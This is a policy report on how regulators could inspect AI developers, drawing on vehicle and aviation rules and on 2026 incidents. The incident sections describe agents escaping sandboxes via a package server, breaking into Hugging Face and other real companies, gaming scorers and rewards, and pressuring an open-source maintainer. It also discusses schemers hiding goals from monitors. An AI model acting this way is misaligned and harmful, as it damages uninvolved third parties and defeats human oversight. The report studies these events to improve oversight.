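### Cars that drive themselves

Regulators already require checks of this sort for AI systems in automated vehicles. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in January 2021, covers systems that drive a car in its lane on a motorway while the driver attends to something else. It first applied at speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

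The carmaker must satisfy an examiner through documents, track tests and tests on public roads. The documents must show how the company identified hazards and how the automated driving system handles each one, and the examiner also audits the company's process for managing safety. On the track, the car must keep its lane, avoid stationary obstacles and cope with another vehicle cutting in. The examiner chooses the exact speeds and distances, so the carmaker can't tune the system to known values. The system must avoid collisions that a competent and careful human driver could avoid. The car must also record when the system was driving and when it asked the driver to take over.

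A few track scenarios can't represent all traffic, so approval depends heavily on the documents and the audit. Germany approved the first car under the regulation, a Mercedes-Benz, in December 2021. Too few people have used such systems since then to judge from accident figures whether the regulation works.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how a self-driving car drives. The transport secretary can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and the government's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the car may drive itself. A company that withholds safety information or gives false safety information commits a crime, and responsible managers can be personally liable. The Act leaves most details of the required evidence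 to regulations, and the government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

California's experience with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows why the law needs such an offence. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise played officials a video of the accident. California's motor vehicle department said it saw only the part up to the first stop, which Cruise disputed, and the department suspended the company's permits. Cruise later admitted it had given federal regulators a false report. California had required documents and testing for the permits, but after the accident officials still depended on what the company chose to tell them.

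### What carries over to general-purpose models

The methods for checking a company's honesty carry over well to AI, because they don't depend on what the company makes. Inspectors can trace published results back to raw records, as the FDA does. Regulators can test products in ordinary use, and they can make it a crime to withhold a bad result. A duty to report late changes would apply to a model's training and safeguards as easily as to an aircraft's software.

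A single pass mark does not work well for general-purpose AI models. The 90-second evacuation limit works because every airliner has to do the same job, and a self-driving car operates on defined roads at defined speeds. A general-purpose model has no single job or defined operating conditions. When a company builds one into a medical device or a car, regulators can apply the existing rules to that product. For the model itself, they can set pass marks only for particular claims, such as how well its filters perform or how fast staff can shut it down.

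Evidence from earlier products is also less useful for AI models than for aircraft. If a new airliner has the same doors as the last one, passengers will probably leave through them at about the same rate. But Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the same developer in the same year, behaved very differently in AISI's simulations.

All these industries have a rule that separates changes a company can make alone from changes that need the regulator first.

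| Product | Change the company can make alone | Change that needs the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner cabin | Adding seats, up to the certified maximum | Different exits, or more seats than the certified maximum |
| Medicine | Minor manufacturing change, which the company reports once a year | Major manufacturing change, which waits for approval |
| Reactor under construction | Detailed design change that stays within set safety limits | Change to the central design requirements or the acceptance criteria |
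| Car with automated driving | Software update that doesn't affect an approved function | Update that does, which needs an extension of the approval |

UN rules handle software updates by auditing the carmaker's whole process for issuing them, so officials don't have to examine each one. That could suit AI developers, who release new versions every few weeks. But the company first judges whether an update affects an approved function, and that judgement is harder to make for a language model. A carmaker can usually say which functions a change to the braking software affects, but a developer that trains its model to refuse fewer harmless requests may not know what else has changed until someone tests the model.

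## Whether the moment before release is the right one

Medicines, airliners and cars go through their main checks before anyone can buy them, and most proposals for AI use the same timing. Just before release, a model is close to the one customers will get, so test results are a better guide to the product than they would have been six months earlier. The public has not used it yet, so a bad result can still prevent harm. A developer with a launch date also has a reason to answer questions quickly, and it may lose that reason after the launch.

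The timing matters most for models with public weights. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter, withdraw a feature or switch the model off if something goes wrong. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this to the copies on other people's machines. Its classifiers and monitors aren't part of the weights, and a skilled user can fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests. A reviewer therefore has to judge what the model could do after users have modified it, and should test it with its refusals removed.

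METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms and is probably necessary. It objects that this approach treats a model like a car or a toy, which endangers the public only once people have it. A powerful model can do damage while still inside the company. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, or the model may pursue goals that nobody gave it.

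METR adds that training is harder to undo than either internal use or release through a company's servers. A developer can end either of those, along with the risks from it, but someone can steal the weights for as long as they exist. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports checking a model before release if its weights will be public, but earlier if it will stay on the developer's servers.

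Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, went further after the attack on Hugging Face. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

### How the attack developed

The attack grew out of attempts to cheat. In spring 2026 OpenAI was training models to work as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. Many of the agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server. On 8 May one agent was given a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. It tried to get online through the package server, failed, and left a file there.

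Four days later another agent that was missing a different file left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found these notes and added their own, and the server became an unofficial message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around that time.

The next signs came during testing. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it with the safety classifiers off. On 26 June, agents taking the test gained administrator rights over the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but the staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' traffic made the server unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter settings and resumed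 its cyber tests on 7 July.

The agents were back on the internet the next day. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks, and broke in using login credentials left exposed online and flaws in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 20 July OpenAI connected the break-in with its own tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number of agents on the message board at about 1,200, of which about 700 joined the attack.

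OpenAI thinks the agents were looking for solutions to steal, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Both think impossible tasks did much to prompt this behavior. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

### Why a check before release would have missed it

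The internal prototype carried out most of the attack, and no release review would have covered it. It was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

Officials previewed GPT-5.6 before its public release on 9 July, but the break-in started two days after the release, and the Sol agents involved were running in a test with reduced safeguards. The behaviour also depended on an unusual combination of impossible tasks, a shared server and hundreds of other agents. Officials testing one Sol agent at a time on solvable tasks would have had little chance of seeing it.

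They would have had even less chance with the product as sold. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and software that customers get. This is the company's own figure, but it suggests a demonstration of the commercial product would have gone well.

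A review before release might have helped if it had examined the company as well as the model. OpenAI had monitored its models' reasoning mainly when staff used them for coding, and less during research runs. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An inspector who asked in June which runs the monitors covered could have found the gap without examining a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the general point that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself.

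Apollo has a second argument for looking earlier, which the attack supports less well. A scheming model, which secretly pursues its own goals and hides them from its developer, might show signs of this midway through training but conceal them by the end. According to Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), such a model escapes detection in its final version only if it chooses well when to scheme and people can't follow its reasoning. Apollo thinks scheming would probably be easier to detect during training, but it is very uncertain about this and says nobody has yet seen such a model emerge in the wild. The agents in July were not an example, since their written reasoning explicitly described their attempts to deceive the scorer.

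But the attack does show that bad habits grew during training. OpenAI reviewed the records and found that agents' attempts to probe the systems around them had increased over part of a training run that led to the prototype. In one case, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. These findings rest on OpenAI's account alone, because METR's investigation did not cover training.

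### Internal use and the law

Companies often use models internally with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than customers get. An internal system may be able to change the company's code or start new training runs. Apollo Research warns that staff may discover what such a system can do by using it, before anyone has assessed it properly.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how five American and European laws, bills and codes treat companies' internal use of AI. The EU's AI Act exempts research before release, but its definition of putting a system into service includes a company's "own use". An assistant that helps researchers build the next model could therefore arguably be either exempt or covered.

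California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address internal use, but neither defines key terms such as "extensively". OpenAI says only a small number of its staff used the prototype, so their use probably would not have counted as extensive, even though the prototype broke into another company.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, and Kwon and Casper conclude that a company couldn't be penalised over a model it used only internally. Officials could still ask for such a model, but only if they knew it existed.

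METR wants developers to test for dangerous abilities at least before a model goes into wide internal use. That would have been too late in this case, since the harm happened in training and testing. Testing a model requires running it, so the place where it runs needs checking first. METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories must have strong security long before anything leaves the building.

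### When a reviewed model changes

A release review also goes out of date. Gottheimer's bill would require another review for a "substantially modified" model, and the EU's code of practice requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change significantly. Kwon and Casper point out that the code lets the company decide what counts as significant. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require regular reports on internal use but don't define which changes require new disclosures between reports.

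The ExploitGym runs show why "modified" is hard to define. Agents were more likely to end up on the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and OpenAI sometimes gave them far more reasoning than its products allow. The standing instructions also made a large difference. A developer can change both without altering the weights. If "modified" refers only to the weights, a change that makes misbehaviour a hundred times more common needs no review, but if it includes every setting, a developer that updates its product weekly would always be awaiting review.

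Legislators could have the first review record the tools, the longest reasoning and the standing instructions it covered, and require another review before the developer went beyond them. AISI lists further changes that might justify a new test, including letting a model handle longer inputs or letting customers fine-tune it. AISI would also test a model that overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks during training, a trigger that doesn't depend on how anyone defines a modification.

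Some changes happen without the developer doing anything, such as when an outsider releases better software for running agents. A regulator can deal with these only if it can reopen a review on its own initiative, much as the European AI Office can evaluate a model on the market when it suspects a systemic risk. When a model's weights are public, someone unconnected to the developer may make the change, and the bill's regulations would have to settle which of them must apply.

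### Three schedules compared

Regulators could examine a model once before release, at set points during training, or continuously through people who work inside the company.

| Schedule | What it could have caught in the Hugging Face case | What it asks of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| One review before release | Perhaps Sol's readiness to leave its permitted scope, if testers set it impossible tasks | A near-final model, and a launch that may have to wait |
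| Reviews at set points in training | The growth in probing, and the rewards for it | Saved versions of the model with their raw reasoning, then training data and records of decisions |
| Continuous presence | The notes in May, the alarm in June and the compromised server in early July | Lasting access to systems, records and staff |

Apollo proposes three kinds of review during training. In the simplest, evaluators test saved versions of the model themselves or send the developer a fixed set of tests to run. A data inspection covers the training tasks, the rewards and what the model did to earn them. For a process review, the developer keeps a log of what went wrong in training and how it responded. The data inspection would probably have been the most useful at OpenAI, because it could have found agents earning rewards for breaking out. A process review would have found less, since OpenAI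 recognised most of the problem only afterwards.

These reviews can run alongside training, so Apollo doesn't expect them to delay releases, whereas tests of the final version hold up the launch until they finish. That is an advantage when, as Axios reports, some testers now get days with a model instead of weeks. But Apollo defines the reviews as covering the training that leads up to a release, which would again leave out the prototype. To include it, a law would have to cover training runs above a certain size, whatever the developer planned to do with the resulting model. A review every three months might also have missed the whole episode, because only 60 days passed between the first note on the server and the break-in.

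OpenAI is now trying something closer to continuous outside evaluation. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company, looking for signs that models try to subvert their developer's controls during training, testing and internal use. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

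Being present isn't enough to catch a problem, since OpenAI's own staff were present and saw parts of this one. One team saw the message board in May, the on-call staff looked into the alarm in June, and others found the compromised server in July. OpenAI admits that by then the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the message board meant. Outsiders whose only job was to look for misbehaving models might have connected these events.

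Embedded evaluators would also have needed someone to act on what they found. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions. An evaluator who disagreed with the staff on call on 27 June would have needed the power to stop the test, or quick access to someone who had it. A release veto would not have helped, because nobody was trying to release the prototype. The length of the stay also matters, since a team that arrived on 1 January for four months would have left before the first note appeared.

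## Keeping models and trade secrets safe during inspection

An evaluator who spends months at a developer, reading training records and using unreleased models, learns things that competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to know. According to Goyal and colleagues, companies resist deeper access because they fear exposing trade secrets and private data. These risks come from different kinds of access. An inspector may be able to read a model's activations without seeing customers' conversations, or read those conversations without being able to copy the model.

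### Theft of the model

Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its classifiers and monitors, and the developer can't switch that copy off. Black-box testers never hold the weights, because they send requests to the developer's servers and get back only the answers. The risk arises when a regulator takes a copy, or when inspectors get accounts on the machines that store the weights. The European Commission can ask for either under the regulation in force since August, and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Energy Department request a copy.

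Nobody could memorise the weights of a large model, which fill hundreds of gigabytes or more. A dishonest visitor would need a storage device or a network connection to steal them, and the developer can control both. A copy on a government server is a bigger risk, because it gives attackers a second target that the developer can't defend.

There is no reliable figure for the chance of theft, but a few supervised inspectors would probably add little to the number of people already able to steal a model, a risk that Anthropic was already dealing with. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists defences the company strengthened from April, after judging that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters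 to block outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

Access credentials are easier to steal than model weights. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and over three weeks they used about $600,000 in credits that the developer had given METR for free, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. In May attackers probed METR's public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information but considers both near misses.

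A stolen key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been much worse, because the thief could have used the model for attacks. Developers can't always keep intruders out either. Unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

### Leaks of designs

In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that customers could work out part of a commercial model's structure from its outputs. At the time, some companies' interfaces returned detailed numerical scores along with the text. The researchers used many of these scores to calculate the width of the models' internal layers, which OpenAI had kept secret. They reconstructed the whole final layer of two of OpenAI's smaller, older models for less than $20, and estimated that doing the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000.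 They didn't recover the rest of any model.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them, which largely stopped ordinary customers from using this method. Grey-box access could make it possible again for inspectors because it includes the scores used in the calculation, a risk that Charnock and colleagues identify. They add that activations and gradients could help someone recover more of a model, possibly including weights, though the research they cite for this used much smaller models than today's.

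The width of a layer is a minor secret, since a competitor that knew it would still have to train the model. Competitors could learn more from the information that Charnock and colleagues put at their highest access level, such as how a developer filters its training data and generates artificial examples. An inspector could leak this information without using the model.

Some leakage is also unavoidable once a company sells access to a model. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use ordinary paid access to extract training data or to distil the model, which means training another model to imitate its answers. Thousands of customers can already try this. An inspector's main advantage over them would be seeing the raw chain of thought, which would probably be more useful for imitation than the finished answers.

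Inspectors can also carry knowledge between companies without meaning to. METR's risk report of early 2026 covered the internal models of four competing developers (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). A researcher who has seen how one company solved a problem can't forget it while reviewing the next. An evaluator that works with several developers is also a more valuable target for attackers, since one break-in could expose several of them.

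### Dangerous findings and private data

Inspectors who test safeguards look for ways around them, and an attacker could use any they find until the developer fixes it. The risk comes from black-box and grey-box access, especially when inspectors can turn off classifiers, use the helpful-only model or fine-tune a model. Notes from these tests can contain working jailbreaks, and transcripts from biology tests can contain information about particular pathogens.

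One finding can have large effects, as when Amazon's report of a jailbreak led the US government to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But the weakness exists whether or not an inspector finds it, and fixing it makes the report much less useful to an attacker. Describing its work with the American and British institutes, Anthropic credits them with having "materially improved the security of our systems". Instructions for making a pathogen, however, stay dangerous after the developer has changed the model.

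Customer data is mainly at risk when inspectors read records. An inspector checking whether a company's staff follow up on flagged conversations may have to read some of those conversations, which can include medical questions or a firm's unpublished plans. Training data can also contain personal information. The risk grows with the number of records the inspector needs. A random sample with the names removed would often be enough, although people can sometimes be identified from what they wrote.

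Tests of the model itself needn't involve customer records. Anthropic says its cybersecurity tests run on separate machines with no access to customer data or sensitive internal systems. Those tests exposed data in 2026, and that data belonged to other companies.

### When the test does the harm

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In each case the model was looking for a hidden piece of information in an exercise built by Irregular, the security firm that also tested Astra for OpenAI. The instructions said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

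Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident in September. It dated from January, and the first search had missed it.

| Model | Runs | What happened outside the test | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems | Attacked after it had been unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
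| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems ran, and got into a security company's database | Kept describing the internet as simulated and continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

Six of these seven runs were among the 141,006 in the first review, a very low rate, but each run could affect strangers who had no part in the test. By its July report, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. The office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the three break-ins had gone undetected for about three months. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic later searched some 481 million transcripts,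 had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models' output had described the setting as a simulation. It withdrew that claim in September. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's output acknowledged possible harm more often, but the model usually continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's good behaviour may also have been luck, since it continued its attack in most replays.

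A Meta model also hacked a real company during a safety test, according to The Next Web, which had reported over the summer that breaches at three laboratories involved a single vendor. The outlet sees a problem in the supply chain for tests. That explanation is consistent with the open connection, but Anthropic's replays suggest that the models' reckless behavior also contributed.

UK AISI had opened the connection on purpose for its July 2026 tests, to see what models could do with the tools a human attacker would have. The tests produced 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs, and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it.

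The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on someone being vigilant. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

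AISI's rate, about 8 per cent of runs, is far higher than Anthropic's, but the conditions were different. AISI's task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed by the intended route. A later review by AISI and Anthropic found that the model also mattered. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. It often continued even after being told its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

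The testers in these incidents needed only black-box access with reduced safeguards, which is the kind of access developers already give most readily. None of the incidents involved activations, gradients or weights. A law that required more tests before release would therefore increase this risk, even if it gave inspectors no new access to a model's internals.

### What Anthropic and AISI changed

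Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and, more briefly, its own cyber tests. It built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

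Under these practices, testers keep cyber tests off the internet by default and check the isolation before every evaluation. They confirm that each task has a solution, because models given an impossible task tend to look for a way around it. They state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the model has no internet access may be false, as it was in July. A monitor follows the model's reasoning and actions and ends the run if the model goes outside the test's scope. Outside tests have since resumed.

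Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the kind of behaviour seen in the three incidents it disclosed in July. It has not yet studied the January incident in the same depth. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is adding finer network controls to its simulated networks, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that the intended solution works. It is also auditing its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

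These changes reduce the quality of the tests. A sealed network is less like the world an attacker works in, and a model may more easily detect that it is being tested. Anthropic allows for some tests with internet access, but wants to work out with the testers whether they can reliably stop a model that goes out of scope. A developer can reasonably set safety conditions for private partners, but a regulator would have to set its own, because a developer that wrote the rules for its inspector could use them to block an awkward test.

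### Interfaces that leave the model where it is

A controlled interface lets inspectors look inside a model while its weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer offers a fixed set of operations. An inspector might send an input and request the activations of one layer, or upload a file of examples to fine-tune a copy of the model. The server records each request, carries it out and returns the result. Charnock and colleagues think some grey-box and white-box methods can work this way.

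This prevents the simplest form of weight theft but does less to reduce design leakage, because the results reveal something about the model. The developer can limit the number of requests or return less precise figures, but either makes the inspector's measurements less precise.

Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails that show who connected and what they did, so that a developer can trace a leak. But these records also show the developer the inspector's unpublished tests. If the European Commission orders a developer to switch off such logging, the tests stay private, but the developer is less likely to notice an inspector misusing their access.

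### Secure enclaves

Secure enclaves are meant to give both sides privacy. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner can't read, and some recent AI chips offer one. An evaluation could run in five steps.

1. The developer and the regulator agree on a program that will run the test, and on exactly what it may send out at the end. Each side reads the code.
2. The program starts inside the enclave. The hardware issues a signed statement, called an attestation, with a short code that identifies the program it has loaded.
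3. Each side checks the signature and compares the code with the one for the program they agreed on. If anyone has altered the program, the codes won't match.
4. The developer sends the weights and the regulator sends its test questions, both encrypted. The enclave can unlock them, but neither side can read what the other has sent.
5. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, the program scores the answers, and only the agreed result leaves.

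In 2024 Andrew Trask and colleagues at OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the British institute. They used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had published years earlier, in place of a commercial one, and the test questions weren't secret. The trial showed that the two sides could run such a test together, but it gives little idea of the cost or speed for a frontier model, which is far larger and has to run across many chips.

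Charnock and colleagues (January 2026) note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. They think enclaves must handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. They say the same of zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that someone ran a stated computation without revealing the data behind it. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), by Alejandro Tlaie and Jimmy Farrell, examines threats and possible safeguards that could let remote evaluators safely get more than black-box access, but it doesn't report a trial.

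Enclaves suit a narrow kind of inspection, in which both sides know the question format and scoring rule beforehand. If only a score leaves the enclave, nobody can read the transcripts, which is how AISI worked out what its agents had done in July. Following up a surprising answer is also hard, because each new question may need a new program that both sides agree on. A long hacking test would be harder still, because the simulated network the model attacks would also have to run inside the enclave.

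An attestation proves which program ran, but it doesn't by itself prove that the developer loaded the model it sells. To help check this, the program could report a hash of the weights, which the regulator could compare with a hash of the released weights. Both sides have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in earlier enclave hardware.

### Rooms, staff and accounts

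On-site access depends on simpler precautions. A developer can have inspectors read documents on company machines in a dedicated room, give their own devices no wireless connection, and escort them through the rest of the building. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some members of an inspection team, on the premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI took place on site.

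METR's inquiry into the Anthropic incidents goes further. It runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. Anthropic says it will give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

Inspecting a model in a secure room prevents most copying of files, but inspectors can still remember and reveal what they see. The usual protections are background checks, contracts and limits on who has access to which information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are testing and for which developer, and they refer to the model by a codename. This limits how much one careless or dishonest employee could reveal, but it also means fewer colleagues can check the work.

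CAISI's agreements already allow government staff with security clearances to work in classified settings. That would help most to protect findings about weapons. It does less to protect trade secrets, because a clearance shows that a government trusts someone with its own secrets but doesn't stop them from later taking a job at a competitor.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that when material is too sensitive to show anyone, an AI system could summarise or analyse it for the inspectors. This would protect the secrets well, but the inspectors would depend on the system's judgement. One reason for caution is that the monitor believed Mythos 5's account of a simulation. The risk is greater if the system has to summarise the reasoning of a model that may be misleading it.

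Time-limited accounts are the cheapest protection. An inspector's login can expire on an agreed date and give access only to what the task needs. A key that expired after a week would have cut short the three-week theft from METR, although a thief can do a lot in a week with a model that has no safeguards. Testers can also keep the key outside the environment where the model works, as Anthropic now asks, so that the model can't take it.

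These arrangements take time from the developer's engineers and security staff, who may never have hosted inspectors. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard protocols and a single contact person to shorten negotiations. A first inspection would probably still be slow, which matters if the law allows only 30 days.

### Which risks remain

The risk that an inspector will steal the weights is the easiest to reduce. Legislators could require developers to give the regulator access to the model on the developers' own servers, and let the regulator take a copy only when it could not answer its question any other way. The regulator would then have to trust those servers to run the right model, so it would need the model's hash and some right to examine the servers. Trade secrets are a strong reason not to hand over weights and training recipes, but a weak reason to stop a supervised team from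 using the model through an interface.

Safeguards can limit leaks of a model's design and of dangerous findings, but can't rule them out. An inspector has to learn about weaknesses to report them, and fixing those weaknesses quickly probably protects the public better than another non-disclosure agreement. For customer data, the inspector can start with counts and anonymised samples, and ask for full conversations only when these point to a problem.

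The precautions against leaks do little to prevent harm from the tests, and some make it worse. A developer that can't see what an inspector is running, because the test is in an enclave or the logs are off, can't step in when the model starts attacking someone else's computers. The regulator would have to step in itself, with a monitor that can stop the run and a person who answers the alarm. AISI, a well-funded government institute, had staff who responded quickly in July but no such monitor, so the alarm reached them days after the first unsanctioned action. A new inspectorate would need both before it switched off any model's safeguards.

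## Who inspects, how long it takes, and who controls the findings

Government testers, private firms and non-profit researchers all examined advanced models in 2026. A law on inspection would have to choose among them, and that choice would affect how many inspectors there are, who pays them and whether a developer can ask them to leave.

### Officials, auditors and non-profits

Government officials can hold security clearances, so they are best placed to judge whether a model's advice on weapons would work. They take no fees from developers, and a statute could require companies to admit them. Their main weakness is staffing, since CAISI has a budget of only about $10 million a year.

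Private firms could probably grow fastest. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Spread evenly, Anthropic's investment alone would be at least $200 million a year, or 20 times CAISI's budget.

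The developer pays for the evaluation, which is an obvious problem. Anthropic accepts this, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, which gives it some protection against pressure. But it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the models.

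Non-profits such as METR have some of the most relevant experience, and METR can raise money without charging developers. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, roughly seven times CAISI's annual funding. But a non-profit still needs a developer's permission to inspect its models.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Evaluators' published rules tend to cover financial conflicts of interest. Apollo Research, for example,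 excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

METR's ties didn't stop it from criticising Anthropic in its May review of the company's risk report. Its lack of authority is the more serious objection, because METR could hire more people and move offices but can't give itself a legal right to stay.

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. The original bill would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. This would have given them a strong reason to volunteer for an audit, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, so the scheme would have depended on how strictly the state supervised the certifiers.

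Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed in AB 1405 that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also receive complaints about them. Enrolment would make bad auditors easier to identify, but it wouldn't restore the audits that the legislature removed from SB 53.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It wants evaluators to see that material and publish evidence and conclusions based on it. It says evaluators should have expertise in testing advanced models, own no shares in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

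Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish | Evaluator in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
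| 2 | More information | Their findings without approval, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and may get more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Limiting new evaluators at first makes some sense, since a careless one could leak something dangerous. But a company that decides when to loosen those limits can also reward evaluators for being agreeable.

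Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, though *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) describes circumstances in which the company may share the architecture.

METR can answer many questions within these limits. For example, it can find out whether staff respond to alarms without knowing how a model is built. The ban on seeing customer data matters more, because an evaluator who can't read customers' conversations may have to trust Anthropic's own account of how the model behaves in real use.

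"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but banks have no say in whether examiners come. Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of examined practice.

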